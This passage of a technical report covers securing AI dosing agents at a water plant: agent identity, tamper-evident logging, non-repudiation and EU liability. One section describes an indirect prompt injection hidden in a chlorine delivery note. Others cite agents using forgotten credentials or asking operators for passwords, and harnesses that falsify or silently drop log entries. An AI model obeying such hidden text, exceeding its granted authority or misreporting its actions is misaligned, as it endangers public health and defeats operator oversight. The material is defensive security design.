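| AIMS | Credentials with two identities, and management over an agent's whole life | Individual draft with unresolved security questions |
| OIDC-A | Agent identity within OpenID Connect | Research proposal |

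The last row refers to *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), which is not a finished standard, though buyers could mistake it for one because of its title.

Transaction Tokens would matter if the dosing agent asked a second agent to analyse the laboratory results. The second agent would need permission to read those results but not to change the dose. Without a standard way to narrow permissions at each handover, engineers have to build this restriction themselves.

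*AI Identity* also criticises an OpenID Foundation proposal for agents that act on someone's behalf. The proposal relies on CIBA, which asks a person for consent through a separate channel, and the review concludes that this cannot keep up with autonomous agents. The water plant would not have that problem, because it would need only two or three approvals a shift.

Companies already sell products for this. IBM's *Agentic AI identity management* advertises control of agents' identities, delegation and access, and records for auditors. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, reports on a platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. Before buying either, a plant's operators should check whether the product can express a limit such as "chlorine setpoint, at most 2.4, until 10:30", and whether the plant's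 gateway can enforce it.

### Why an authenticated agent can still make a bad request

Suppose the agent reads the delivery note for a new batch of chlorine solution. Someone has hidden a sentence in it, in white text on a white background, telling the agent that the solution is weak and that it must raise the dose to 2.6. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should follow.

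The agent then requests 2.6. Its certificate is valid, the supervisor delegated the task, and the value is within the limits. The gateway can verify the agent's identity, but it never receives the document that led to the request. CISA and ASD's ACSC list prompt injection among the security risks specific to AI in OT, in addition to the ordinary risks that access control addresses.

Narrow authority limits the damage. The misled agent can go no higher than 2.6, while an agent with an operator's account could also have switched off the high-chlorine alarm. Requiring the operator's approval adds protection only if the operator checks the claim. An agent misled by the delivery note will still give a fluent explanation of why the dose must rise, so the approval screen should show measurements more prominently than the agent's reasons.

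In this case, the measurements can show that the claim is false. If the solution really were weaker, the chlorine at the outlet would fall while the dose stayed the same. If the probe still shows 0.82 milligrams per litre an hour after the new batch went into use, the claim is probably false. The gateway could hold any requested increase that the outlet reading does not support and refer it to an operator. It should not reject such requests automatically, because some increases, such as the one after heavy rain, are meant to take effect before the chlorine falls.

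The plant can also keep untrusted text away from the agent with authority over the dose. A separate program, with no permission to request anything, could read each delivery note and pass on only the concentration as a number. Someone could still falsify the number, but a number cannot contain an instruction, and software can reject values outside the normal range. Booth and colleagues propose recording where an agent's prompts and data came from and using that record to decide what the agent may do. For example, once the agent has read a document from outside, the plant could require approval for every request the agent makes for the rest of the shift.

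An agent may also exceed its authority without any hidden instruction. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials while pursuing its goal. For example, it could use an old contractor account that nobody closed to bypass every limit in its token. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes an October laboratory test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen found that AI agents could navigate unfamiliar industrial systems and move physical equipment.

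Agents can also ask people for help, and NIST points out that an agent may use this to request a password. Operators need a rule against typing passwords into a conversation with an agent.

The plant's ordinary dosing model reads only numbers, so a hidden sentence cannot mislead it, although a false reading still can.

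## Keeping tamper-evident logs of requested actions

Access controls cannot stop every bad request, so the plant also needs a record of what each learning system requested and what happened next. An ordinary log might record the dosing agent's request after the heavy rain in a single line, "10:21 agent dose 2.4 OK". That "OK" could mean that the agent asked for 2.4 milligrams per litre, an operator approved it, the PLC received it or the pump sped up.

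### Four records for one dosing request

Each of these events can happen without the next. If the operator refuses a request for 2.9, there is a request and a decision but no command. If the dosing line is blocked, the PLC accepts the command but the chlorine level does not change. An effect can also occur without a request, if someone turns up the pump by hand. A log of only successful changes would miss an agent that asks for 2.9 every ten minutes and never gets it.

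The plant should therefore write four records, shown here for the request at 10:20.

| Field | Request | Decision | Command | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request number | 7301 | 7301 | 7301 | 7301 |
| Time (UTC) | 10:20:04 | 10:21:37 | 10:21:40 | 11:00:00 |
| Written by | Authorisation server | Authorisation server | Gateway | Historian |
| Identity | Dosing agent, for the shift supervisor | Operator 17, by badge | Gateway, to the dosing PLC | Dosing pump and outlet probe, through the PLC |
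| Model version | Hash of the agent's release | – | – | – |
| Inputs | Hash of the readings, forecast and laboratory results | Hash of what the approval screen showed | Hash of the token | Hash of the batches of readings |
| Output | Raise the dose from 2.0 to 2.4 | Allow 2.4 until 10:30 | Write setpoint 2.4; PLC accepted it | Pump from 50 to 60 strokes a minute; outlet chlorine from 0.74 to 0.82 |
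| Approval | Needed, because the change exceeds 0.2 | Operator 17 approved 2.4 | Token valid | – |
| Previous record | – | Hash of the request record | Hash of the decision record | Hash of the command record |

The model version matters because a plant that retrains monthly runs 12 different models a year under the same name. The hash of the inputs is useless unless the plant also keeps the inputs. With the model version and the inputs, an engineer can rerun a numerical model and check that it still produces 2.4. This may not work for an agent built on a language model. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that engineers usually build some randomness into such models, so the same inputs can give a different answer. The plant therefore has to store that agent's full output.

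Current standards do not require all these fields. CENELEC's draft amendment lists six (time, source, category, type, event identifier and result), so a supplier can leave out the model version, the inputs and the approval. AIMS, the proposal for agent credentials, is now a working-group draft at the IETF. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the minimum fields in AIMS include the requested action but not the values that determine its effect. A log could therefore meet that minimum by recording "set dose" without a number. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, reached its final draft in August.

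### Why the agent must not write its own log

None of the four records in the table comes from the agent. The software that runs an agent, often called a harness, passes messages between the model and the outside world and usually also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

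In a further test, one harness deliberately falsified its log while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because it only showed that nobody had changed the log after the harness wrote it.

Careful reading was an unreliable way to detect altered logs. When the researchers altered 115 logs in one place each, two AI models noticed 49% of the alterations. A third flagged 85%, but also 42% of the genuine logs. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37%. Detection was far better when the researchers also recorded the traffic between harness and model outside the harness and compared that record with the log. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine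 logs.

Logs can also be incomplete without any attack. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked calls the model had made. If the dosing agent's harness worked this way, a reply containing requests for both 2.4 and 2.9 would not appear in the log.

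Approvals also need a record outside the agent. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent's log records that a user confirmed an e-mail in the chat window, but the authorisation server has no matching permission. The log entry is evidence only that the agent's interface registered a click.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call sign a receipt for what it received. At the water plant, that service would be the gateway, or a PLC new enough to sign. The agent should have no account on the log server, which should accept new entries from the other machines but reject edits. Different people should administer the agent and the log.

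The plant's own administrators could still edit the log, as could an intruder who gained their access.

### Hash chains and their open end

A hash chain makes later changes visible. If *e<sub>i</sub>* is the log's entry number *i*, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the chain is

*h<sub>i</sub>* = H(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *e<sub>i</sub>*),

starting from a fixed value *h*<sub>0</sub>. Each hash therefore depends on every entry so far. For the dosing request, *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e*<sub>4</sub> are the records of the request, decision, command and effect.

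Suppose an intruder changes the approved dose in *e*<sub>2</sub> from 2.4 to 2.9. The hash of the second entry changes to *h*<sub>2</sub>′. The next hash becomes H(*h*<sub>2</sub>′ ‖ *e*<sub>3</sub>), which also differs from the original although *e*<sub>3</sub> is unchanged, and *h*<sub>4</sub> changes in the same way. If the intruder leaves the stored hashes alone, they no longer match the entries. If he recomputes all three, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who has kept the original *h*<sub>4</sub> can detect the change.

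Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the intruder has nothing to recompute. If he removes *e*<sub>4</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub>, the first three entries still satisfy the formula, and nothing in the chain shows that it was ever longer.

As with stored readings, the remedy in both cases is an anchor, a copy of the latest hash kept outside the intruder's reach. If the plant sends one every hour, up to an hour of entries remains exposed. An agent that makes 48 requests in each eight-hour shift makes 144 a day, so sending the model's supplier one hash after each request would take 4.6 kilobytes a day.

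### Keys that change after every entry

An anchor needs a connection, which a pumping station at a remote reservoir may have only once a day. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a method for such cases. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key *A*<sub>0</sub>. In simplified form, the logging machine does the following for each entry *j*:

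1. It adds the entry to the hash chain, which gives *h<sub>j</sub>*.
2. It computes a MAC with the current key, *z<sub>j</sub>* = MAC(*A<sub>j</sub>*, *h<sub>j</sub>*), and stores it with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, *A*<sub>*j*+1</sub> = H(*A<sub>j</sub>*), and erases *A<sub>j</sub>*.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine after entry 500. He finds *A*<sub>501</sub>, but to change an earlier entry he would need *A*<sub>500</sub> or an older key, which he can't compute from *A*<sub>501</sub> because nobody can run the hash function backwards. The trusted machine can compute every key from *A*<sub>0</sub> and check the whole log.

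If the intruder deletes the last ten entries, he can't write a new entry 491, because the machine has erased *A*<sub>491</sub>. He could leave the log at entry 490 and hope that it looks like a breakdown, so the method ends every log with a closing record, which he can't forge after entry 490 either. A log that stops without a closing record needs an investigation.

The method cannot protect entries written after the break-in, since the intruder then holds the current key and can log anything. The trusted machine could also forge entries, as any holder of a MAC key can. Later schemes avoid this second weakness by using signatures with private keys that change in a similar way.

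Flaws in the logging software can defeat this protection. Many logging programs put entries in a queue before securing them, and an intruder who gains control quickly enough can change the queue. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) describe another weakness in an earlier system, which stored its check values unencrypted next to the entries. An intruder could delete recent entries and restore an old check value that matched the shorter log. Their system, Nitro, secures each entry immediately and encrypts the check values it stores.

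Schneier and Kelsey considered their method unnecessary where a fast, reliable connection is always available, because the machine can send each entry away as it writes it. The water plant's gateway can do that on a normal day. Changing the keys would protect the entries that accumulate while the connection is down.

### Logs built as trees

Checking an entry in a hash chain takes a lot of data, because the verifier needs every entry between that entry and the latest hash. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) replaced the chain with a hash tree that grows as entries arrive. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses essentially the same tree.

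The tree allows two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log and works like the proof for one batch of readings in a day's data. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains every entry in an older version, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose the log holds the four records of one dosing request, and a supplier has kept its root, *R*<sub>4</sub>. A second request adds four more records. If *S* is the hash that covers the new records, the new root is

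*R*<sub>8</sub> = H(1 ‖ *R*<sub>4</sub> ‖ *S*).

To prove consistency, the plant sends only *S*. The supplier puts its own copy of *R*<sub>4</sub> into the formula and compares the result with *R*<sub>8</sub>. If someone had altered one of the first four records, the new root would depend on a different value in place of *R*<sub>4</sub>, and it would be infeasible to find an *S* that still made the formula produce *R*<sub>8</sub>. Other log sizes can require a few more hashes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains that the length of an inclusion proof grows with the logarithm of the number of records.

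The 1 in the formula is added before hashing two other hashes, while a 0 is added before hashing a log entry. Laurie's specification of Certificate Transparency requires these different prefixes. Without them, someone could present two joined hashes from inside the tree as a log entry.

Crosby and Wallach tested their design with records from their department's servers, repeated until the log held 80 million entries.

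| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| New entries, each with a signature, on one processor core | 1,750 a second |
| New entries if another processor makes the signatures | 10,500 a second |
| Inclusion proof for a random entry | About 3 kilobytes |
| The same proof with a hash chain | About 800 megabytes |
| Consistency proof | 1.2 to 2.5 kilobytes |
| Inclusion proofs for recent entries, held in memory | 8,600 a second |
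| Inclusion proofs for entries anywhere in the log, mostly on disk | 32 a second |

The speeds come from a test on a 2009 desktop processor with SHA-1 and 1024-bit signatures, both of which are now too weak. Modern hashes would make the proofs somewhat larger. The design is far faster than the water plant needs, since the plant's agent produces only 144 × 4 = 576 records a day, or about 210,000 a year. An inclusion proof for a year's log takes at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

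### Witnesses, timestamps and write-once storage

A consistency proof compares two versions of a log that the same person has seen. A dishonest plant could keep two logs, one for the supplier and one for the regulator, and give each valid proofs. The supplier and regulator can detect the fraud only if they compare roots.

Independent witnesses make that comparison routine. Each witness stores the last root it signed. When the plant presents a new root, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. If readers accept a root only when two of three witnesses have signed it, two conflicting logs would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. The supplier, the regulator and a neighbouring water company could serve as the water plant's witnesses.

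Someone has to audit the log, though. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows that nobody will ever audit a particular root can change the entries behind it.

The plant can date the log with a trusted timestamp. It sends a hash of the log to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs both. This proves that the log existed in that form by that time, but not that its entries carry the right times. If the plant gets a timestamp only at midnight, someone could add a false entry at 23:00 and mark it 10:21. With hourly timestamps, an entry that is missing from the 11:00 version but present in the 12:00 version must have been added between the two, whatever time it carries. The plant can also copy each timestamp into the log to show that the entries after it were added later.

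All these methods detect deletion but do not prevent it. According to Schneier and Kelsey, preventing it requires storage that can be written but not erased, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. Crosby and Wallach's tree suits such storage because its finished parts never change. Someone can still steal or break the disc, so the plant needs a second copy in another building.

### Where the SCITT standards stand

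The IETF is standardising logs of this kind in a project called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025) set out the basic design in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. An issuer signs a statement about a product, and a transparency service adds it to a verifiable log and returns a receipt. The IETF published the design as RFC 9943, a proposed standard, in June 2026.

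The parts needed to build compatible products should follow soon. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page in late November, the programming interface was with the editor for publication. The IETF's steering group was due to consider one receipt format on 17 December, and a second had just become a working-group draft.

The page also lists 39 related documents, more than a dozen of them about AI agents. They are mostly proposals by individuals, and anyone can submit one. *Open Action Record*, submitted on 18 November, covers authority, approval and outcome, like the four-record design. A plant that buys a logging product "based on SCITT" should ask which document the product follows. The plant could already use RFC 9943 to register the root of each day's log as a signed statement, and keep its own format for the records inside.

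### Whether a blockchain adds anything

A blockchain is a hash chain that many computers keep copies of, with rules for agreeing on the next block. It's useful when parties who distrust each other need one shared record and have nobody to keep it for them.

If the water company runs all the computers, it can rewrite all the copies. Its private blockchain then protects against tampering by the company no better than an ordinary hash chain, and it has more machines to maintain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain for agent records but acknowledges that a log run within one organisation does not by itself remove the need to trust the operator.

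A public blockchain supplies an outside anchor, where the plant can publish a root while keeping its records private. *Agent Flight Recorder*, another 2026 design, combines this kind of anchoring with a hash chain and a hash tree. It is meant to add less than a millisecond per event by anchoring in the background, and it explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

Witnesses and a timestamping authority provide the same protection as a public blockchain, but more simply. The better reason to use a blockchain is that it does not depend on a particular witness staying honest and in business for 20 years. A plant that keeps records that long could publish one root a month to a blockchain as a backup. More than that would be hard to justify for a single company.

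### When clocks, storage or the logger fail

The four records come from three machines, and their clocks may disagree. If the gateway's clock is three minutes slow, it dates the command 10:18:40, before the approval, and an investigator might conclude that the agent had bypassed the operator. The hashes in the last row of the table prevent this mistake. The command record contains the hash of the decision record, so the decision record must have existed first, whatever the clocks showed. The plant should also log in UTC, because 02:14 local time occurs twice on the night the clocks go back.

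Schneier and Kelsey's method also lets logging machines check each other. Two machines exchange their latest hashes and times, and each records the other's hash in its own log. If the times differ too much, each also logs an error. Anyone rewriting the gateway's log would then have to rewrite the authorisation server's log too to avoid detection.

Many controllers overwrite their oldest entries when storage fills up, whether by accident or because of an attack. If a PLC has room for 10,000 entries, an intruder who causes one failed login a second can overwrite all the earlier entries in less than three hours. CENELEC's draft describes this kind of flooding and, from security level 3, requires a warning when storage reaches a set threshold. A better defence is to forward entries immediately and reserve separate space for dosing records, so that failed logins cannot displace them.

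Logging software can also lose entries when it is busy. In seven stress tests, Zhao and colleagues found that an existing tamper-evident system lost between 31% and 98% of its entries, while Nitro lost at most about 2%. They ran these tests on a 36-core server under extreme load. The gateway logs only a few hundred records a day, so it is not at risk, but a historian that logs every access to its data might be.

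A logger that has crashed looks the same from outside as one that an intruder has switched off. The plant can have each logger write a numbered "still running" entry every minute, and raise an alarm after two are missing. This limits how long a logger can be down unnoticed, but someone still has to find out whether it crashed or an intruder switched it off.

The draft requires components to protect their essential functions when storage is full or logging fails, so the PLC must keep dosing even if its log is broken. The learning system need not be allowed to act without a log. The gateway could refuse the agent's requests until logging works again, while operators keep the water safe by adjusting the dose at the local panel and writing down what they do.

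For this rule to work, the gateway has to save an "about to send" entry before it sends a command. If it crashes between the two steps, the log contains that entry but no result, and an engineer can look up the current setpoint in the PLC. If the gateway sent the command first, a crash could leave a changed dose with no log entry. When the connection to the log server returns, the server should store the delayed entries with both their original and arrival times.

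### Events that nobody recorded

Hashes, signatures and witnesses protect only the entries that reach the log. Zhao proves this formally for a party that writes its own records. If the party could have left out a forbidden action without changing any independent record, its records would look the same whether or not it had done so, and no check of them can establish that every action complied. Proving a violation is easier, because a single authenticated action without a permission is enough, provided the log of permissions is complete.

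Financial auditors test separately whether recorded events happened and whether all events were recorded. The water plant can do the same by comparing its records in both directions. Every command in the gateway's log should match a decision and a setpoint change in the PLC, and every setpoint change should match a command or an entry from the local panel. If the gateway shows 12 commands for the day and the PLC counted 13 changes, someone has used another route or the gateway has lost a record.

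A missing record does not prove wrongdoing. In one of Zhao's cases, the authorisation server's log for the relevant hour disappeared when staff moved it to new storage, and the correct verdict is that nobody can determine whether the agent had permission. The loss still deserves a separate finding, because otherwise people would have an incentive to lose logs.

The plant can also compare its logs with its chemical stock. At a chlorine dose of 2.0 milligrams per litre, treating 10,000 cubic metres of water a day uses 20 kilograms of chlorine a day. If the logs show 2.0 all day and the tank has lost 24 kilograms, there is a leak, a faulty instrument or a dose change that nobody logged.

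## Proving who was behind an action

People can dispute who was behind an action even when the log is complete and unaltered. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), the first part of the main international standard on non-repudiation, covers how to generate, transfer, store and verify evidence for such disputes. It leaves the decision to someone else, such as a court or an arbitrator.

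### Four kinds of evidence for one message

Suppose the supplier of the water plant's dosing model discovers that its latest release sets doses too high in cold water, and sends the plant a signed warning through a message service. *Multi-Party Non-Repudiation*, by Onieva, Zhou and Lopez, describes four kinds of evidence that such a message can leave.

| Evidence of | Who makes it | Who keeps it | False claim it counters |
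|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Supplier | Plant | The supplier never sent the warning |
| Receipt | Plant | Supplier | The plant never received it |
| Submission | Message service | Supplier | The supplier never handed it to the service |
| Delivery | Message service | Supplier | The service never passed it on |

The names for these kinds of evidence vary. Part 3 of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2020) uses "delivery" for evidence that the recipient makes, and "transport" for the message service's evidence that it passed the message on. ISO/IEC confirmed that part as current in March 2026, so both vocabularies remain in use. A buyer should ask who signs the evidence, because a service can truthfully certify delivery to a mailbox that nobody at the plant reads.

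Evidence should identify the parties, the message, the time and the policy that applies. The policy is a set of rules, agreed in advance, on what counts as evidence, how long to keep it and how to resolve a dispute.

Digital signatures are the usual tool, but a MAC can also serve as evidence if a trusted third party alone holds the key. Onieva and colleagues also describe a version in which the sender and recipient have tamper-proof modules containing the same key, but the sender's module can only create MACs and the recipient's can only check them. This could suit sensors that are too slow to sign, provided that whoever installs the keys does so correctly.

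### Why neither side should get its evidence first

If the supplier sends the warning and then asks for a receipt, the plant can read the warning and never sign. After an overdose, it could deny having known about the fault. If the plant has to sign first, the supplier can keep the receipt and send nothing. Even if both sides are honest, a network failure halfway through can leave them with different evidence.

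Zhou and Gollman (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, designed an exchange that uses a trusted third party as little as possible. Applied to the warning, it works like this:

1. The supplier encrypts the warning with a new key, signs the encrypted text together with a label for this exchange, and sends it. The plant cannot read it yet.
2. The plant signs a receipt for the encrypted text and the label.
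3. The supplier signs the key and the label and sends them to the third party.
4. The third party publishes the key with a signed confirmation that ties it to the label and to both parties.
5. Both sides fetch the confirmation. The plant can now read the warning.

If the plant stops after step 1, it holds text it cannot read. If the supplier stops after step 2, neither side has the confirmation that both need to complete their evidence. Once the third party publishes the confirmation, both can get it.

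Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, checked this reasoning with a theorem prover for any number of participants, who may quit at any time. A judge can conclude from the plant's evidence that the supplier sent the warning, but from the supplier's evidence only that the plant had the encrypted text and could have fetched the key. Bella and Paulson note that a recipient normally wants the confirmation in order to win a later dispute. But a plant might prefer not to know about a fault, so the contract should treat publication of the key as receipt of the warning.

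The third party is hard to eliminate. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that, in their model, no fair exchange is possible without a process that every party trusts. Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou (2002), in *An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols*, cover weaker protocols that work without one. Some assume that both sides have equal computing power, and in others fairness depends on the number of rounds. Zhou and Gollmann (1997), in *Efficient non-repudiation protocol*, save effort by involving the third party only when one side fails to get its evidence. But Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, proved that in any fair and timely contract-signing protocol of this type, a signer who trusts the other side enough to hold off calling the third party gives that side an advantage.

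Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe a simpler arrangement, in which the third party collects both items and then forwards them. This is enough for contracts and model releases. For an urgent safety warning, delivery matters more than fairness, so the supplier should send it unencrypted through every channel it has and ask for the receipt afterwards.

### From a valid signature to a responsible party

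A valid signature shows that someone used a particular private key to sign particular data. An investigator must make four more assumptions to conclude from this that an operator approved a dose.

| Premise | What can defeat it in a plant | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the signer could use the key | A technician restores a server's backup, including its key, on a spare machine | A security chip that never releases the key |
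| The signer saw what they signed | The screen shows 2.4, but the software signs 2.9 | A separate display on the badge reader |
| The certificate was valid at the time | The plant revoked it at 02:00, but the gateway received the new list at 06:00 | Dated revocation lists |
| The clock was right | A slow clock dates a signature before the revocation | A timestamp from outside the plant |

If the investigator is 95% sure of each of the four premises and they are independent, he or she can be only about 81% sure of the conclusion. The premises are rarely independent, because an intruder who controls a server may be able to use its key, change the display and reset the clock.

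Even when the key's owner and the certificate provider follow the rules, a thief can use a stolen key to make signatures that appear valid. Under eIDAS, the European Union's main law on electronic signatures, a qualified signature is valid only if its certificate was valid at the time of signing. A qualified signature is one that meets the regulation's strictest requirements and rests on a certificate from a supervised provider. After a request to revoke a certificate, the provider has up to 24 hours to publish the revocation, which takes effect only on publication. If a thief copies a key at 02:00, the plant reports it at 08:00 and the provider publishes the revocation at 20:00, the thief has 18 hours to make signatures that pass this check. He can also backdate signatures he makes after the revocation. An investigator should therefore doubt any signature whose first outside timestamp is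 later than the revocation.

It is harder to prove that the signer saw and understood the content. Onieva and colleagues consider the main problem in signature law to be that people can be liable for signatures they did not understand or know about. They describe a proposal by the cryptographer Ueli Maurer to record a deliberate act as part of the evidence. At the water plant, the operator could type "2.4" instead of tapping a button, which would be better evidence that she had noticed the value.

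### When the signer is a learning system

A dosing model's server signs the model's requests, and the model has no access to what is signed. A valid signature shows that software with access to the key signed the request. The signature would be just as valid if altered training data, a hidden instruction or an ordinary error had led to the request.

The signature also does not determine who is responsible for the request. ISO/IEC defines the "evidence subject" as the entity responsible for the action, or associated with the event, that the evidence concerns. A manager who signs a contract fits both descriptions, but a model server that signs a request is only associated with it, and a person or company has to be responsible.

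Under eIDAS, only a natural person can create an electronic signature. Companies create electronic seals, which work the same way technically. A model can create neither, so the server's signature is at most the seal of the company named in the certificate. If the integrator, the firm that installed the system, ordered the certificate in the water company's name, the supplier's software seals its requests on the water company's behalf. The parties should deliberately choose which company the certificate names.

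Another part of Maurer's proposal could help them. The owner of a key declares in advance that they accept liability for signatures made with it, and in a dispute this declaration counts instead of the certificate. Nobody can revoke the declaration, so it should be valid only for a short time. The model supplier could issue one for each monthly release.

### An overdose and four denials

Suppose the water company buys its dosing model in January 2027. An integrator connects it to the plant's sensors, and the model supplier's contract lets the plant's staff retrain the model every month. In July, the staff add a year of dosing records from a data supplier.

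At 04:05 on 12 August, the model server signs a request to raise the dose from 2.0 to 2.9 milligrams per litre. The operator approves it at 04:07. By 05:00, chlorine at the outlet has risen from 0.8 to 1.7, above the plant's limit of 1.2. A customer with asthma needs hospital treatment after a shower, a family's aquarium fish die, and a fish farm loses its stock.

The operator says the screen showed cloudy water, which needs more chlorine. The integrator says it only connected the parts and the model chose the dose. The model supplier says the plant has retrained the model, so it is no longer the supplier's product. The data supplier says its records were accurate for the site they came from.

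| Record | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request | Someone used the server's key to sign "2.9" | Whether the model or other software on the server produced the value |
| Approval, with a stored copy of the screen | Someone with the operator's badge approved 2.9, and the screen showed a cloudiness of 4 | Whether she could have known that 4 was wrong |
| Readings signed by the PLC | The PLC recorded a cloudiness of 2 | Whether the true value was 2 |
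| Signed settings file | The integrator chose a scaling factor that doubles the reading | Whether the plant had given it the wrong sensor range |
| Training manifest | Staff trained the August model on the purchased records | Whether those records raised the dose |
| Signature on the purchased records | The data supplier delivered this file | Whether it knew how the plant would use the file |

The records narrow the dispute considerably, since they expose the scaling error. But they contradict none of the four statements outright.

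### Reproducing the decision

An engineer loads the August model, gives it the logged inputs and gets 2.9 again. The model therefore did compute this dose from these inputs, and the request is unlikely to have been forged. But the result does not explain why the dose was so high.

To investigate that, the engineer changes one thing at a time. Because the manifest lists the purchased records separately, she can retrain the model without them. She can also enter the correct cloudiness.

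| | Correct cloudiness (2) | Doubled cloudiness (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the purchased records | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Model trained with them | 2.3 | 2.9 |

Each problem alone adds 0.2 to the dose, but together they add 0.8, so half of the increase comes from their interaction. Correcting either problem would have kept the dose at 2.3 and the outlet at about 1.1, within the limit. The integrator and the data supplier can therefore each correctly say that the overdose would not have happened without the other's contribution. Further testing cannot settle how to divide the responsibility, because that is a legal question.

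Retraining with a different random seed might by itself change the result by 0.1, so the engineer should train several models for each row.

Randomness makes it harder to reproduce the decision of an agent built on a language model. If the engineer repeats the agent's 04:05 decision 100 times and never gets 2.9, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent produces this value less than about 3% of the time. At 3%, it would still happen about four times in a day's 144 similar requests. The replay therefore does not prove that someone forged the request. Recording the random seed helps if the plant runs the model itself on unchanged software and hardware. If another company hosts the model, that company may have replaced it since then.

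Continuous retraining makes it harder to recover the version of a model that took an action. If a model takes one reading per second and updates itself after each one, a copy saved at midnight is 14,700 updates old by 04:05. To recover the version that ran at 04:05, the engineer has to repeat all of those updates in the same order.

### What signatures and logs count for in court

An EU court cannot reject a signature, seal or timestamp as evidence solely because it is electronic or not "qualified". Qualified services give the party relying on them an additional advantage.

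| Qualified service | Legal effect under eIDAS | Use at the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature | Equivalent to a handwritten signature | A manager approves a model release |
| Electronic seal | The court presumes that the data are unaltered and come from the named company | The supplier delivers a model |
| Timestamp | The court presumes that the time is accurate and the data are unaltered | The plant dates each day's log |
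| Registered delivery | The court presumes that the named sender sent the data and the named addressee received them at the stated times | The supplier sends a warning |
| Electronic archive | The court presumes integrity and origin during storage | The plant stores old logs |
| Electronic ledger | The court presumes that the records are unaltered and in the right order | The plant logs requests |

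The plant and its supplier can buy a registered delivery service to act as the trusted third party in a fair exchange, instead of building their own. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1945* (2025) sets rules for validating qualified signatures and seals.

The regulation excludes trust services that a defined group of participants uses only within a closed system. This exclusion probably covers the plant's own certification authority. A court can still consider its signatures, but without these presumptions. A qualified timestamp on each day's log would be a cheap way to gain one of them.

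None of the presumptions covers whether a record is true. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using records from its Horizon accounting system, and the courts generally presumed that the computer worked properly. But faults in the software had created false shortfalls, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024. Secure signatures would have made those records more persuasive without correcting the errors.

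### Who pays under product liability law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's old rules on defective products and explicitly treats software as a product. National laws based on it will apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was at fault.

Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for certain damage. The customer with asthma and the family with the aquarium could claim, but the fish farm could not, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that companies that sell AI agents under their own brand are liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

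The directive would treat the four parties differently:

- The model supplier is a manufacturer. Its argument that the plant retrained the model would probably fail, because changes that a manufacturer authorises count as within its control, and it stays liable for defects that result from them.
- The integrator is liable as a manufacturer if it sold the system under its own name or developed the faulty part.
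- The data supplier's position is unclear. The directive does not list data as a product, but its definition of a component includes intangible items, so a claimant could argue that training records are one.
- The operator is an employee and not a manufacturer, so the directive does not make her liable.

The water company may be liable too, because the directive defines products as all movable goods, which probably includes the water itself. The directive also covers software a company develops for its own use, so building the model in-house would not avoid liability.

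If several companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from any of them. That company then has to recover the others' shares under national law, which is when the records of the overdose matter most. The directive does not cover the water company's own losses, such as the cost of flushing the pipes. Whether it can recover those depends on its contracts and national law.

Logs can also help the injured person. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. Claims can arise up to ten years later, so a plant or supplier that wants to defend itself needs to keep logs for much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum.

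The EU dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament, including how to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 26 October that EU lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules.

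### Whether signed logs shift blame to the operator

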